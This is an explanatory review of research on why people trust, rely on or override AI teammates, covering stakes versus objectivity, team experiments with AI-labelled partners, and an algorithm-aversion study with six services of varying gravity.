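# Why people undervalue AI teammates on high-stakes tasks and trust them more on objective ones

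## What is meant by trusting, relying on and overruling an agent teammate

An agent teammate is an AI system that does its own part of a shared task alongside people and acts with some independence. People readily accept some of its output and reject or redo the rest, and their choice seems to depend largely on the task. One common explanation is that people trust an agent less the more harm an error would do. Another is that they trust it less the more a task seems to depend on opinion, intuition or feeling rather than fact. These explanations are often offered together, but an experiment can support one without testing the other.

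A buyer at a furniture factory might ask an agent to compare three hinge suppliers. The agent estimates the cost per hinge from each, including freight, duty and likely rejects, and recommends Supplier B. The buyer pastes the cost figures into her budget without checking them, but signs with Supplier C, whose staff she has known for years. Her actions alone don't establish that she trusts the agent's calculations and distrusts its advice, though they suggest it.

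### Four things that studies measure

Perceived capability is how able people judge the agent to be, whatever its measured performance. A researcher could measure it by asking the buyer how often she thinks the agent picks the best supplier. Trust is a wider attitude. Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, defines it as the expectation that an agent will help a person achieve her goals when the outcome is uncertain and she could come to harm. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) adopts the same definition. Reliance is a behavior, the extent to which the buyer acts on the agent's output. She overrides the agent when she reverses its output or action or replaces it with her own, as she does when she signs with C. She would have delegated the decision if she had let the agent place the order without first reviewing its choice.

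A person can judge an agent capable without trusting it. Lee and See name three grounds for trust in a machine, which are its performance, how it works, and the purpose its designers built it for. Capability falls only under performance. If the buyer learns that the agent's vendor takes a commission from Supplier B, she can still rate the agent's skill as highly as before but stop trusting its recommendation.

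A person can also trust an agent without relying on it, or rely on it without much trust. Lee and See borrow a scheme from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behavior as far as circumstances allow. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to engage it, or find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Conversely, the buyer may have had little faith in those cost figures but pasted them in because the budget was due at five o'clock. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a review of 133 studies, cites one experiment in which assertive wording made people rely more on an AI without trusting it more, and another that found no direct effect of assertiveness on reliance.

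An override doesn't always mean the buyer distrusts the agent, either. The factory may require its buyers to spread orders among suppliers, or she may know something that nobody told the agent, such as that B's owner is about to retire. If she never overrides the agent, it may be because she never checks its choices.

Researchers use the word "trust" for different measurements, which affects how their results should be read. The National Academies committee observed that many studies of performance treat trust as reliance on, or compliance with, another agent. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) distinguish perceived trust, which people report, from demonstrated trust, which their behavior shows. They argue that trust ratings do not show whether someone relied on an AI in the right cases.

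*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes two common measures of reliance. Both require the person to answer before seeing the AI's advice, and neither measures whether changing that answer was wise. The switch fraction is how often people drop their first answer and adopt the AI's. Weight of advice is used for numerical estimates and measures how far people move toward the AI's figure. If the buyer guesses freight at 10 cents a hinge, the agent estimates 20, and she settles on 15, her weight of advice is 0.5 because she moved half the distance.

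### Three properties of a task

A task's stakes are how much harm an error would do. Its weight is how much the team's result depends on it, and a critical task is one with a great deal of weight. In the experiments, an objective task is one that people see as having a measurable or factual answer, and a subjective task is one that they see as resting on opinion, intuition or feeling.

A task's weight is how much it counts toward the team's result, while its stakes depend on the harm a mistake could do. The last move in an office chess tournament can decide the whole result, but a blunder hurts nobody. At the furniture factory, checking the paint for lead may add nothing to the sales figure by which the firm judges the team, but a mistake could poison a child.

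Stakes and objectivity are harder to separate because the best-known high-stakes examples, such as sentencing an offender or diagnosing a mental illness, also call for judgment. If a researcher compares either of these with a trivial sum and finds that people prefer a human for the serious task, the preference could come from the potential harm, the need for judgment, or both. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (2021), a survey of experiments on AI-assisted decisions, lists risk and subjectivity as two of four dimensions on which tasks vary. Weight in a team's result is not one of the four. In the survey, tasks from law, medicine, education and finance are mostly high in stakes and usually require expertise, while leisure and artificial tasks are mostly low in stakes and do not. Emotion may also complicate the comparison. *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in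 Machine Learning* (2024) offers the plausible hypothesis that higher-stakes tasks are more emotionally charged, and that people regard emotional decisions as a human strength.

People do not always turn away from machines when an error would be serious. In *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (2021), people judged how well automated systems would do various tasks compared with humans. The ranking broadly fitted the idea that humans seem better suited to serious tasks such as diagnosing mental illness. But participants also expected machines to beat humans at predicting the spread of infectious diseases, and they answered during the COVID-19 pandemic, when most people probably saw the stakes as high. Epidemic forecasting also looks like calculation, which might explain their answer. This one example does not prove that objectivity explains the difference, because the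 two tasks also differ in complexity and in how uncertain the answer is.

A cleaner design keeps the task the same and changes one property. *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work* (2026) does this with stakes. Participants assigned tasks to either a human or an AI worker. One group saw the tasks with no mention of stakes. In a separate study, each person saw 63 tasks, 21 labeled "low stakes", 21 "medium" and 21 "high", and the researchers kept the answers of 600 people. If people assign the same task to the human more often under one label than under another, the task's subject matter cannot be the reason.

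However, participants who are merely told that a task is "high stakes" lose nothing if the AI errs. Lee and See define trust in terms of situations where a person could come to harm, so an experiment without real exposure may be measuring perceived capability instead. The survey of AI-assisted decisions similarly notes that low-stakes tasks may not create the vulnerability that a study of trust requires.

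### Computing and deciding

The saying that people trust machines to compute but not to decide distinguishes between parts of the work a machine performs. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides what a machine can take over into four functions: acquiring information, analyzing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. A system can perform each function to a different degree, from fully manual to fully automatic. In the hinge purchase, the agent acquires information when it collects quotes, analyzes it when it works out the costs, and selects an action when it recommends B. Placing the order would be carrying the action out. The buyer accepted the agent's analysis of the costs but balked at its recommendation.

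In this example the analysis is objective and the selection is subjective, but other tasks can combine them differently. An agent that always picks the lowest of three prices is making a selection that anyone can check. An agent that reads a supplier's emails and rates how honest they sound is only analyzing, but many people would call that a matter of intuition. The buyer may therefore have refused for at least three reasons. She may object to a machine making the selection at all, think that choosing a partner takes a feel for people, or fear what a bad supplier would do to the factory, although a wrong cost figure could do as much damage.

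Letting an agent recommend a choice also differs from letting it act on that choice, because the person can still reject a recommendation. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), 20 students rated how much they would trust a general-purpose agent with five tasks. The highest mean trust, 3.95, went to a task that involved subjective judgment and moderate stakes but produced only a recommendation. The sample was small and the margin slim, since two other advisory or low-stakes tasks scored at least 3.85. Still, the result fits badly with the idea that people avoid using an agent whenever a task involves judgment, and keeping the final decision may matter more to them.

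### When rejecting the agent is a mistake

Over-reliance means following a machine when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. Lee and See give older examples of both. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene after an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost part of their benefit. For AI, *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) gives the example of a doctor who rejects an accurate diagnosis, possibly leading to a patient's death.

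To count such errors, researchers look at cases where the person's first answer and the AI's advice differ and one of them is correct. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sets out the four possible outcomes. When the AI is right, switching to its advice is correct reliance on the AI, and keeping the first answer is under-reliance. When the person is right, keeping the first answer is correct self-reliance, and switching is over-reliance.

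Suppose the buyer and the agent disagreed in this way on 40 past orders, and the best supplier for each is now known. The agent was right on 25, and she switched on 10 of those. She was right on the other 15, and she held firm on 12. She used good advice 40 percent of the time and resisted bad advice 80 percent of the time, so her main problem is under-reliance. She ended up with 22 correct orders. If she had followed the agent every time, she would have had 25, but she would also have accepted 15 bad recommendations. Raees and Papangelis would consider that compliance rather than appropriate reliance, which is the ability to tell good advice from bad and act on the difference.

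Calibration is the match between how much people trust a system on a task and how well it performs that task. Lee and See use "overtrust" for trust that exceeds the system's capability and "distrust" for trust that falls short of it. They use "functional specificity" to describe how a person can trust one function of a system and not another. If the agent adds up freight charges faultlessly but picks suppliers badly, the buyer's trust is well calibrated when she trusts it with the charges and not with the suppliers. Uneven trust across tasks is therefore not evidence of prejudice by itself.

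A person undervalues an agent when she believes it performs worse on a task than it has been measured to perform. If the agent picks the best supplier 70 percent of the time and the buyer believes it does so half the time, she undervalues it, even if she is right 90 percent of the time herself and does well to ignore it. She can also under-rely on the agent without undervaluing it, out of loyalty to C. Undervaluing also differs from algorithm aversion, psychologists' term for preferring a human's judgment to that of an algorithm that is at least as accurate. To show that people undervalue an agent, somebody must have measured its performance. This is easy for freight costs, but there may be no agreed score for which supplier would make the better partner. Without a score, one can show that people prefer their own judgment but not that they undervalue the agent's.

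Well-calibrated trust does not guarantee good results. The National Academies committee cites conflicting findings on this. Knowing when to trust a machine helps little if the person and the machine tend to succeed and fail on the same cases. Relying on an AI that does a task worse than a person would can still make sense if it frees the person for something more important.

### Tool or teammate

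Much of the older research behind these terms dealt with autopilots and industrial controllers, which people treat as tools. *Human–Autonomy Teaming* (Lyons, Sycara and colleagues, 2021) illustrates what changes with a teammate. A pilot whose life depends on an autopilot still sets its heading and altitude much as he would pick a floor in an elevator. The same pilot would likely recoil if his commanders replaced his trusted wingman with an autonomous drone on a dangerous mission. The autopilot performs a rigid function that he can easily verify, but with the drone he has to give up control and wonder whether it will help him when he needs it and whether it understands the threats as he does.

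On this view, a teammate has its own role in a task where each member depends on the others. It pursues the team's goals, adapts to events its designers did not foresee, and communicates. A spreadsheet formula for the cost of a hinge is a tool, whereas an agent that collects the quotes, asks the buyer how much a late delivery would hurt, and warns her that B's factory has closed is much closer to a teammate. The boundary is not sharp. Lyons and colleagues concede that all machines run on algorithms, so whether one counts as automated or autonomous depends on how the person working with it sees it. An experimenter who tells participants that a program is their "teammate" therefore changes the situation, even though the program itself may be the same.

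Some workplaces already treat agents as junior colleagues. In *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (2026), an interview study, one participant's team treated its agent like a new hire and gave it low-stakes tasks in internal chats, where colleagues could correct its mistakes. Another participant compared this with giving a junior employee easy tasks first and more autonomy later. This is a sensible way to build trust, but it only shows colleagues how the agent handles easy tasks. When they consider giving it a serious task, they will have little evidence of how it performs on such work, and their trust will depend largely on what they assume machines are good at.

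## Team experiments: how people rate an artificial teammate and its part in the work

If people assume that machines are bad at a task, they should rate a machine's work lower than identical work by a person. Researchers test this by changing whether participants believe a teammate is a person or a machine, while keeping its behavior much the same. Other experiments vary how much of the team's work the machine controls. Participants have sometimes rated a supposed machine lower for equal results, and they often dislike giving a machine control. It is still unclear whether they value a machine less on the most important tasks.

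### The same partner under two labels

In *Human-AI Collaboration in a Cooperative Game Setting*, Ashktorab, Liao and colleagues (2020) ran a word-association game with 164 people hired through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. In such games, one player typically knows a secret word and gives one-word hints, the other tries to guess it, and they win or lose together. Participants rated partners they believed to be human as more intelligent, more creative and more likeable than partners they believed to be AIs. They also felt more rapport with the supposed humans and described them in more positive words. But the researchers found no difference in how often the pairs won or how many turns they needed.

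Worse results therefore can't explain the lower ratings. Participants seem to have judged the partner less capable because it was labeled an AI. They may still have rated the AI about right and the supposed human too generously, so the gap doesn't show that they undervalued the AI. A researcher could settle this by asking players to predict how many of the next ten words their partner would get right, and then counting how many it did. We also can't tell from the ratings whether people override a partner more often when they think less of it.

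In a second study, *Effects of Communication Directionality and AI Agent Differences in Human-AI Interaction* (2021), the same group varied who led the game, with 199 participants and more than one AI agent. The bias against the AI changed with the direction of communication and with the agent. Wang and colleagues report the group's finding that agents seemed more intelligent when they gave the clues. They suggest that people focus on how the agent does that job and then overestimate its general intelligence.

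Blame might also explain the finding. If the agent guesses "river" when the word is "bank", everyone can see the mistake. If the agent offers "river" as a hint and the person fails to think of "bank", she may blame herself. Either way, the finding doesn't show that people think more of an agent when its part is critical, because a bad hint loses the round just as a bad guess does. The games in the second study also went better with some agents and directions than with others, so the ratings may partly reflect real differences in play. But McKee (2022) points out that two agents can bring a team similar benefits while its human members strongly prefer one of them.

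Some researchers run "Wizard of Oz" studies, in which a person secretly plays the AI. Rosero, Dinh and colleagues (2021), in *Two Many Cooks*, planned such an experiment using the cooking game Overcooked 2. The same confederate would play both the "human" and the "AI" teammate and reply only with emoticons, so any difference in how competent the teammate seemed should come from whether participants believed it was a human or an AI. But the confederate knows which part they are playing and may unintentionally play it differently.

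Musick, O'Neill and colleagues (2021), in *What Happens When Humans Believe Their Teammate is an AI?*, put 46 all-human teams through a teamwork simulation. In two of the conditions, they led participants to believe that one or more of their teammates were autonomous agents. When they interviewed the teams afterward, different themes came up depending on who participants thought they had worked with. Interviews like these can show how people reason about a teammate, but not how much less capable they think an AI teammate is.

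Schelble and colleagues, in *Investigating the Effects of Perceived Teammate Artificiality on Human Performance and Cognition*, found that participants who thought their third teammate was artificial performed worse overall than those who thought it was human. The belief had no significant effect on how similar the teammates' mental models (their understanding of the task and of one another) were, though it did change how alike participants felt the team's thinking was. *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025) similarly found that teams with an "AI" teammate, secretly controlled by a human expert, performed worse than all-human teams and improved less with practice.

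Believing that a teammate is a program can harm a team's results without lowering anyone's opinion of the program's ability, because people may explain less to it. Rosero and colleagues cite earlier research in which people communicated less with autonomous teammates than with human ones. When experimenters presented the agent as a teammate rather than a tool, people communicated with it more and the team performed better. Poor coordination could therefore explain much of the harm to team performance in these studies.

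People's opinions of an AI teammate's ability do seem to affect whether they use what it offers. *Social perception in Human-AI teams* (Harris-Watson, Larson and colleagues, 2023) reports two studies. In one, participants watched videos and imagined adding one of eight AI teammates to a team. In the other, a person played the AI in real laboratory teams. In both, people were more receptive to an AI they saw as warm and competent. Competence was particularly important for whether they drew on its knowledge and accepted it as a member. With human colleagues, by contrast, people tend to prefer someone likeable but incompetent to someone competent but unpleasant. An AI that seems less able may therefore lose more influence than a person would, because being likeable does less to make up for it.

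### When the agent controls more of the work

In *Examining the Impact of Varying Levels of AI Teammate Influence*, researchers varied how much control an AI teammate had over the team's shared resources, whereas the label studies keep the machine's job fixed. People's own performance could stop improving when the AI increased its influence over time, and could improve more when the AI reduced it. A highly influential AI also made the work feel more mentally demanding.

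Although the work became harder, none of this consistently changed whether people accepted the AI. They accepted it when it used its influence to help them reach their personal goals. This counts against the idea that people turn against an agent as its part grows. However, control over resources is only a rough measure of how much an agent's part matters, because an agent might hold all of a team's fuel in a game that the team would win on foot.

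Some independence seems to make people more likely to see an agent as a teammate. In *Is it me or is it us*, 94 people each encountered agents with no, partial and high autonomy. Compared with an agent that had no autonomy, they saw a partly autonomous one more as a member of the team and less as a tool. They also felt that its role was more distinct and the work more interdependent. These results concern membership in the team, and people could accept an agent as a teammate without thinking much of its work.

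*Adapt and Overcome* studied how much autonomy an AI teammate should have in incident response, the work of containing an emergency such as a cyberattack. The researchers gave 103 participants ten short scenarios that varied the agent's autonomy and the circumstances, then followed up with 22 interviews. They concluded that teams could set an agent's autonomy separately for each phase of the work, based on how formal the procedures are and how predictable the tasks are. Neither criterion measures potential harm, since a technician who shuts down a hospital's network may be following a strict procedure but still putting patients in danger. The study gives some support to the idea that people judge an agent's role by the kind of task, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the stakes or of how much a task contributes to the result.

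It also asked people to imagine an agent. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) gives a reason to be careful with such answers. Its participants made 365 judgments of possible agent failures. They had experienced the failure in 187 cases, found it plausible but hadn't experienced it in 114, and found it implausible in 64. People who had experienced a failure rated it as less severe than people who had only read about it. In the statistical model, the difference was 0.60 when the readers found the failure plausible and 0.84 when they didn't. People who had experienced a failure also rated it as more noticeable than those who only found it plausible.

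Psychologists see a similar pattern in choices between gambles, where people give more weight to a risk they read about than to the same risk learned from experience. If this is also true of teammates, surveys based on scenarios will make people look warier of agents than they are after working with one. The comparison is limited because nobody assigned the failures at random. People who lost a week's work to an agent may have stopped using agents, and those who continued may have experienced milder versions of the same failure.

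### Whether people value an agent less on critical tasks

The claim that people undervalue an agent on a team's critical tasks rests on indirect evidence. A direct test would give the same agent a critical task in some teams and a minor one in others, then measure how capable people think it is and how often they override it. Searches found no such experiment, though one may exist. Wang and colleagues note that people often treat agents unequally and relegate them to subordinate roles, so the question is hard to study in ordinary work, where few agents hold critical roles.

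It would be easy to test whether a task's importance affects how people judge an agent's ability. A team could estimate ten quantities for a warehouse, with an agent supplying one of them. The agent's figure would count for 60 percent of the team's score in half the teams and 5 percent in the other half. The agent would give identical figures in both groups and nobody would come to harm in either, so the weight of its task would change while its skill and the stakes stayed the same. Participants would first predict how accurate the agent will be, then accept its figure or replace it with their own. If they predicted lower accuracy when the figure counted for more, that would show that importance affects their judgment.

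The closest study to this is a robot experiment, *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (2018). A critical state is one in which the robot's choice of action matters a great deal. The researchers asked participants whether they would take control from the robot in each of six situations, two of which were critical. Participants tended to take control in the two critical situations, even when they had no need to, and to leave the robot alone in the others.

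What participants knew about the robot also affected how often they took control. Some received only a summary statistic about its behavior, while others saw examples of what it did in critical states. Those who saw it act correctly tended to take control less often. Those who saw it choose wrong actions took control more often, including in one situation that was only weakly critical. At least part of people's caution therefore came from not knowing how the robot would behave at important moments, rather than from a refusal to let a machine handle them whatever it did.

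People can override an agent more often on critical tasks without thinking any less of it. For example, a person might know that an agent gets one answer in ten wrong, and might consider the effort of checking an answer equal to 2 points of the team's score. If an answer is worth 10 points, leaving it unchecked loses 1 point on average, so she shouldn't check it. If it is worth 50 points, the average loss is 5 points, so she should. Assuming her checks catch every error, she will override the agent on one in ten of the critical answers and none of the minor ones, even though her estimate of its ability is correct and is the same in both cases.

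A higher rate of overrides on critical tasks therefore doesn't by itself show that people undervalue the agent. The researcher would need to find that people overestimate the agent's error rate when the task is critical, or that they replace correct answers. In the robot experiment, people took control when they didn't need to, but they couldn't be sure of that at the time, so the result doesn't show that they were wrong to do it.

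*Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams* (2024) tracked how far an AI's remarks affected the language that teammates used with one another, separating terms central to the task from peripheral ones. When the AI was unhelpful, teams could resist its influence on central matters but remained open to it on peripheral ones. They seem to have guarded the important part of the work more closely. They were right to, since the AI was unhelpful, so the finding can't show that people would reject good help on the same matters. The AI's influence did not depend on high trust or on people seeing it as a member of the team, which suggests that an agent can influence a team that doesn't trust it.

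### Control, visible mistakes and hard tasks

If a direct test found that people override agents more in important roles, they might be doing so because they want control of the result, because mistakes in those roles attract attention, or because important tasks are often hard and the agent does them badly. Each reason would call for a different remedy, and it would be reasonable to rate the agent's ability lower only if it performed worse.

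The desire for control has the best support. *Fitts' List Revisited* (2025) tested four ways of dividing a physical task between a person and a robot, with either one controlling position and either one controlling force. Participants finished fastest when the robot controlled both. But they rated autonomy, usefulness and engagement highest when they controlled position themselves, whoever controlled force. Giving up control of position reduced their sense of autonomy more than giving up control of force did.

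Something similar happens when the agent assigns the work. *Team Performance and User Satisfaction in Mixed Human-Agent Teams* (Abuhaimed and Sen, 2024) examines the role of the allocator, who decides which teammate does which tasks. It describes earlier experiments with one person and one agent, in which teams performed better when the agent was the allocator, but people were indifferent or less satisfied. Agents have some advantages in this role. For example, an agent can assign a type of task to whoever has done it best so far, whereas a person may keep it because she enjoys it, even if she isn't good at it.

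Abuhaimed and Sen measure satisfaction with the procedure separately from satisfaction with the agent. This is useful because people can respect a colleague's judgment and still resent being told what to do. *The New Social Image* (2026) found signs of that resentment toward AI. It presented participants with a workplace AI that was high or low in competence and high or low in proactivity. They saw the AI as more of a teammate when it was less proactive, describing it as cooperative and supportive. When it was both competent and proactive, they called it "dominant and assertive", and one participant felt that its decisions left no room to disagree.

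These studies measure satisfaction, engagement or the role people assign to the agent. None shows that people who want control also rate the agent as less capable. The desire for control can explain why someone would override an agent she considers excellent, but not why she would undervalue it.

If visible mistakes explain how people rate an artificial teammate, ratings should depend on how easily people can spot a failure and whom they blame for it. In *Meet My Sidekick!* (2026), a robot helped with motivating, sorting and arranging tasks that included planned mistakes. Participants rated its competence at a mean of 4.82 for motivating, 4.05 for arranging and 3.78 for sorting. The Bayes factor for an effect of task was about 14, so the ratings were about 14 times as likely if the task affected them as if it didn't.

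That ranking is surprising if people trust machines more on objective tasks, since motivating someone depends on feeling and sorting usually has a right answer. A possible reason is that an object in the wrong box is easier to recognize as a failure than an ineffective pep talk. How the robot presented itself also mattered. When it had a single identity throughout, the researchers found no evidence that ratings fell across the tasks, even though it made the same planned mistakes. They call this result surprising, though it doesn't prove that there was no decline. Perhaps separate identities made it easier to blame a particular one for each failure.

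However, an important role isn't always visible. In the human part of *TeamBench* (2026), each member of a three-person team took a different role, either planning, executing or verifying. The verifiers sent a median of 5 chat messages per session, compared with 8 for the planners and 10 for the executors, yet participants saw the most value in the verifier's role. The ratings were close together and came from only 11 team sessions, so the ranking may not be reliable. But they show why an experimenter should ask participants which role they consider critical rather than assume it is the busiest one.

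Expectations may matter as much as attention. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which more intrusive systems encouraged interaction but also raised expectations of valuable advice, risking disappointment. Teammates may likewise expect more of an agent because it has a critical role, so that an ordinary error looks like incompetence. No experiment here separates that effect from a general distrust of machines.

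Two of the label studies suggest opposite effects of task difficulty. In the control task with the secret human expert, teams that thought they had an AI member did about as well as human-only teams on easy tasks, with no significant difference, and difficulty affected the two kinds of team differently. This fits the idea that a supposed AI teammate hurts performance more as tasks get harder. But in the study by Schelble and colleagues, participants who believed they had an AI teammate did significantly better on the hardest task than those who believed they had a human one. The tasks differed, and either result could depend on details of the game.

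We can't learn much from either result about agents that really do get worse on hard tasks, because both concern how a belief affects the team. If an agent also does worst on the critical tasks, researchers who don't measure the agent's accuracy will mistake people's good calibration for prejudice. This is the main reason a direct test would have to keep the agent's answers identical in both roles.

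### Teammates built on language models

Many of the agents in these experiments behave little like the ones people now work with. In Abuhaimed and Sen's experiments, the agent succeeded or failed at random, with a fixed probability that the researchers set for each type of task. Everyone can see when such an agent fails. An agent built on a language model can give a persuasive explanation for a wrong number, so its teammates may miss the error and fail to override it.

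In Wizard of Oz studies, a person secretly plays the machine, so the "machine" has a person's common sense and makes a person's mistakes. These studies can measure the effect of labeling a teammate as AI, which was their purpose, but not how people react to the strengths and failures of a real agent. The label may also mean something different to people now. When Ashktorab and colleagues ran their first game in 2020, few participants could have worked with anything like today's language models. *Building Better Human-Agent Teams* (2023) cites research showing that trust becomes more objective and more dependent on ability after people have interacted with automation. People who use an AI every day may start an experiment with a different opinion of it, so the gap found in 2020 may no longer be the same size.

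Opinions of AI teammates seem to have shifted, at least on competence. *Out of sync* (2026) cites recent studies in which people commonly see AI teammates as competent but lacking warmth, whereas people in the 2020 word game rated the supposed AI lower on both intelligence and likeability. In the 2026 study, 17 undergraduate teams worked over five weekly sessions with one of two versions of an agent called Alex Ivy, each with a different social role. The researchers suggest that a supportive, approachable persona might help an agent gain acceptance while people discount its competence. If they are right, a company that makes its agent friendlier so that a team will accept it could lead the team to listen to it less.

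Word-game studies now use language models as well. Sidji, Smith and Rogerson, in *Human-AI Collaboration in Cooperative Games*, observed and interviewed 54 people who played Codenames, a game of one-word clues, with a language-model assistant. Cazalets, Janssens and colleagues (2025), in *Human Alignment*, paired people with either a language model or another person in a game where both players try to arrive at the same word. They mainly study how people adapt to the machine rather than how able people think it is. But researchers could easily use the same games to repeat the 2020 comparison with a partner that people might meet at work.

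*TeamBench* comes closer to real agent work. Besides all-human teams, it included 17 sessions in which one person worked with two agents, under settings that mirrored the benchmark's tests of agents working alone. Researchers could use a design like this to give an agent the verifier's job in one session and a lesser job in another, then count how often the human partner overruled it. With 18 people across all 40 sessions, the study is too small to settle how role affects override rates, though it has most of the necessary setup.

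Outside the laboratory, people already bring serious work to AI. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) scored 249,834 conversations with an AI assistant by whether the task could be undone, who would see the result and how large its impact would be. The researchers rated 44 percent of the tasks as consequential and another 12 percent as high-stakes. They call this measure "criticality", but it mostly reflects a task's stakes rather than its weight in a team's result. The figures don't show how many other important tasks people chose not to bring, or what they did with the answers. Someone who asks an assistant to draft a contract may sign it as it stands or rewrite every clause, and the conversation would count as consequential either way.

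## The consequences experiment: choosing a weaker human when errors are serious

In *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity*, Filiz, Judek and colleagues (2023) tested whether serious consequences turn people away from a better machine. They told 143 students at a German university that the machine was better than the human, varied the consequences of an error, and paid the students for choosing well. About half of the students who faced a serious task chose the weaker human, compared with fewer than a third of those who faced a trivial one.

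### Six services with the same odds

Each student played a businessperson who sells a service and must decide whether an algorithm or human experts will carry it out. The researchers gave each student only one of six services. Depending on the service, the human experts were drivers, doctors, legal specialists, matchmakers trained in psychology, chefs or meteorologists.

Throughout the experiment, the algorithm had a 70 percent chance of success and the human expert had a 60 percent chance. Students received €2 for turning up and another €4 if the service succeeded, so choosing the algorithm added €2.80 on average and choosing the human added €2.40, a difference of 40 cents. A card drawn from a pack of ten decided the outcome, and students could see that seven cards won if they had chosen the algorithm and six if they had chosen the human. They also had to answer test questions first, and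 the researchers excluded anyone who failed twice. The students therefore very likely knew that the algorithm was the better-paying choice.

Before choosing, each student rated how serious the situation was, from 0 to 10.

| Service | Mean gravity rating | Chose the human expert |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluating MRI scans | 9.42 | 11 of 24 (46%) |
| Driving passengers | 8.88 | 12 of 25 (48%) |
| Assessing criminal case files | 8.68 | 12 of 22 (55%) |
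| Selecting recipes for cooking boxes | 7.87 | 9 of 23 (39%) |
| Matchmaking for a dating site | 6.33 | 6 of 24 (25%) |
| Forecasting the weather | 5.52 | 6 of 25 (24%) |

The researchers classed the first three services as serious and the last three as trivial. In the serious group, 49.3 percent of students chose the human, compared with 29.2 percent in the trivial group. If the kind of service made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear about 1.4 percent of the time.

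Filiz and colleagues had predicted the opposite. They reasoned that people put more effort into important decisions, so students with a serious task would pay more attention to the success rates and choose the algorithm more often. They call this result the "tragedy of algorithm aversion", because people avoided the better algorithm most often where a failure would do the most damage. If people chose this way for 1,000 real services of each kind, with the same odds, their aversion would cause about 49 extra failures among the serious services, such as a missed tumor, and 29 among the trivial ones, such as a dull date.

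Filiz and colleagues count a choice as algorithm aversion only if the person knows the algorithm is better. A student could have believed the 70 percent figure completely and still wanted a doctor to read the scan, so aversion in this sense doesn't mean the students undervalued the algorithm.

### What the comparison leaves open

In a framing experiment, researchers keep the mathematics of a choice the same and change the story around it. No patient here had a scan misread, and a student whose criminal assessment failed lost the same €4 as one whose recipes failed. The experiment therefore shows what people choose when they only imagine harm to somebody else and choosing the human costs them 40 cents on average. A student might give up that much to express the view that machines shouldn't judge criminals, but not accept ten extra mistakes in every hundred real cases. Real responsibility could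 also strengthen people's preference for the human. Filiz and colleagues suspect that a larger reward for success in the serious scenarios would change little, but they haven't tested this.

The scenarios also differ in ways other than gravity. Filiz and colleagues mention complexity, subjectivity and moral considerations, and with only six scenarios it's difficult to separate their effects. The three serious services had the highest shares of students choosing the human, but this would happen one time in 20 even if gravity were irrelevant, because there are 20 ways to pick three services out of six. Testing more students on the same six services wouldn't solve the problem, because any other property that the three serious services share would explain the result equally well.

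The researchers tried all ten ways of splitting the services into two groups of three, and only the split by how serious an error would be produced a significant difference at the 5 percent level. When they split the services by whether the work needs human skills such as empathy, the shares choosing the algorithm were almost identical, at 60.8 and 60.9 percent. That result and the three quarters of students who chose the algorithm for matchmaking are some evidence against perceived objectivity as the explanation here, though the researchers didn't ask how objective each task seemed. The next largest difference came from splitting the services by how common automation already is in each field, with students choosing the algorithm 68.5 percent of the time for the more automated services and 52.9 percent for the others.

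Filiz and colleagues also compared each student's own gravity rating with their choice. With each extra point on the scale, the probability of choosing the algorithm fell by 3.9 percent. They argue that this holds regardless of the scenario, but most of the highest ratings came from students who had the scans, the driving or the criminal files, so this analysis also can't separate gravity from scenario. It would be better to vary the harm within one scenario, as they suggest themselves, for example by comparing scans for a life-threatening disease with scans for a milder one. The students also didn't find the trivial services all that trivial, giving them an average gravity rating of 6.54.

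### Whether high stakes can justify a weaker judge

Suppose a machine errs in 10 percent of cases and a human in 20 percent, and an error causes a loss of L whoever makes it. The expected loss is 0.10L with the machine and 0.20L with the human. These losses are 10 and 20 when L is 100, and 1,000 and 2,000 when L is 10,000. Raising L therefore increases the extra loss expected from choosing the human.

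The machine is the better choice even for a cautious person, who might accept a worse average result to avoid a disaster, as people do when they buy insurance. Each option here has only two possible outcomes, an error or no error, and the machine is less likely to make an error. A difference in price wouldn't justify switching to the human as the stakes rise either. If the human were cheaper by 50, it would make sense to hire the human when L is below 500, because the saving would matter more than accuracy. Above 500 the machine would be the better choice, so higher stakes favor whoever is more accurate.

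Unlike handing the decision to a weaker human, checking the machine's answers becomes worthwhile once an error costs enough, as with a teammate's critical answers. If a check costs 50 and catches half of the machine's errors, it prevents an average loss of 5 when L is 100 and 500 when L is 10,000. When L is 10,000, the machine alone costs 1,000 on average, the machine with a check costs 550 and the human alone costs 2,000. If a decision seems too important to leave to a machine, it therefore makes sense to have somebody check it, but not to have a less accurate person make it instead.

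The students couldn't choose an algorithm with a doctor checking its results. Some of those who chose the human might have preferred that option, but the experiment would still have counted them as averse to algorithms.

### Where this argument fails

The calculation assumes that a machine's errors do no more harm than a person's. If each machine error did three times as much harm, the expected loss would be 0.30L with the machine and 0.20L with the human, so the human would be the better choice. A tired doctor might overlook a small tumor, whereas a program might swap two patients' reports and harm both. Machine errors can also cluster. If fifty hospitals use the same program, all of them may miss the same kind of tumor, while their doctors would probably miss different ones. A health service might reasonably accept a somewhat higher expected loss to avoid such clusters.

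People may also doubt the stated accuracy. A hospital manager who hears that a program errs 10 percent of the time might suspect that the vendor tested it on easy scans. If she thinks the true figure is equally likely to be 10 or 40 percent, her best estimate is 25 percent, and she should prefer a doctor who errs 20 percent of the time. The same doubt would apply to a trivial task, so it can explain the students' choices only if they had more reason to doubt the algorithm on serious tasks. They may have had such a reason. Filiz and colleagues concede that people would expect an algorithm to do well at weather forecasting, while self-driving technology is less advanced. Although the cards fixed the odds of being paid, students could still have doubted the accuracy stated for self-driving cars.

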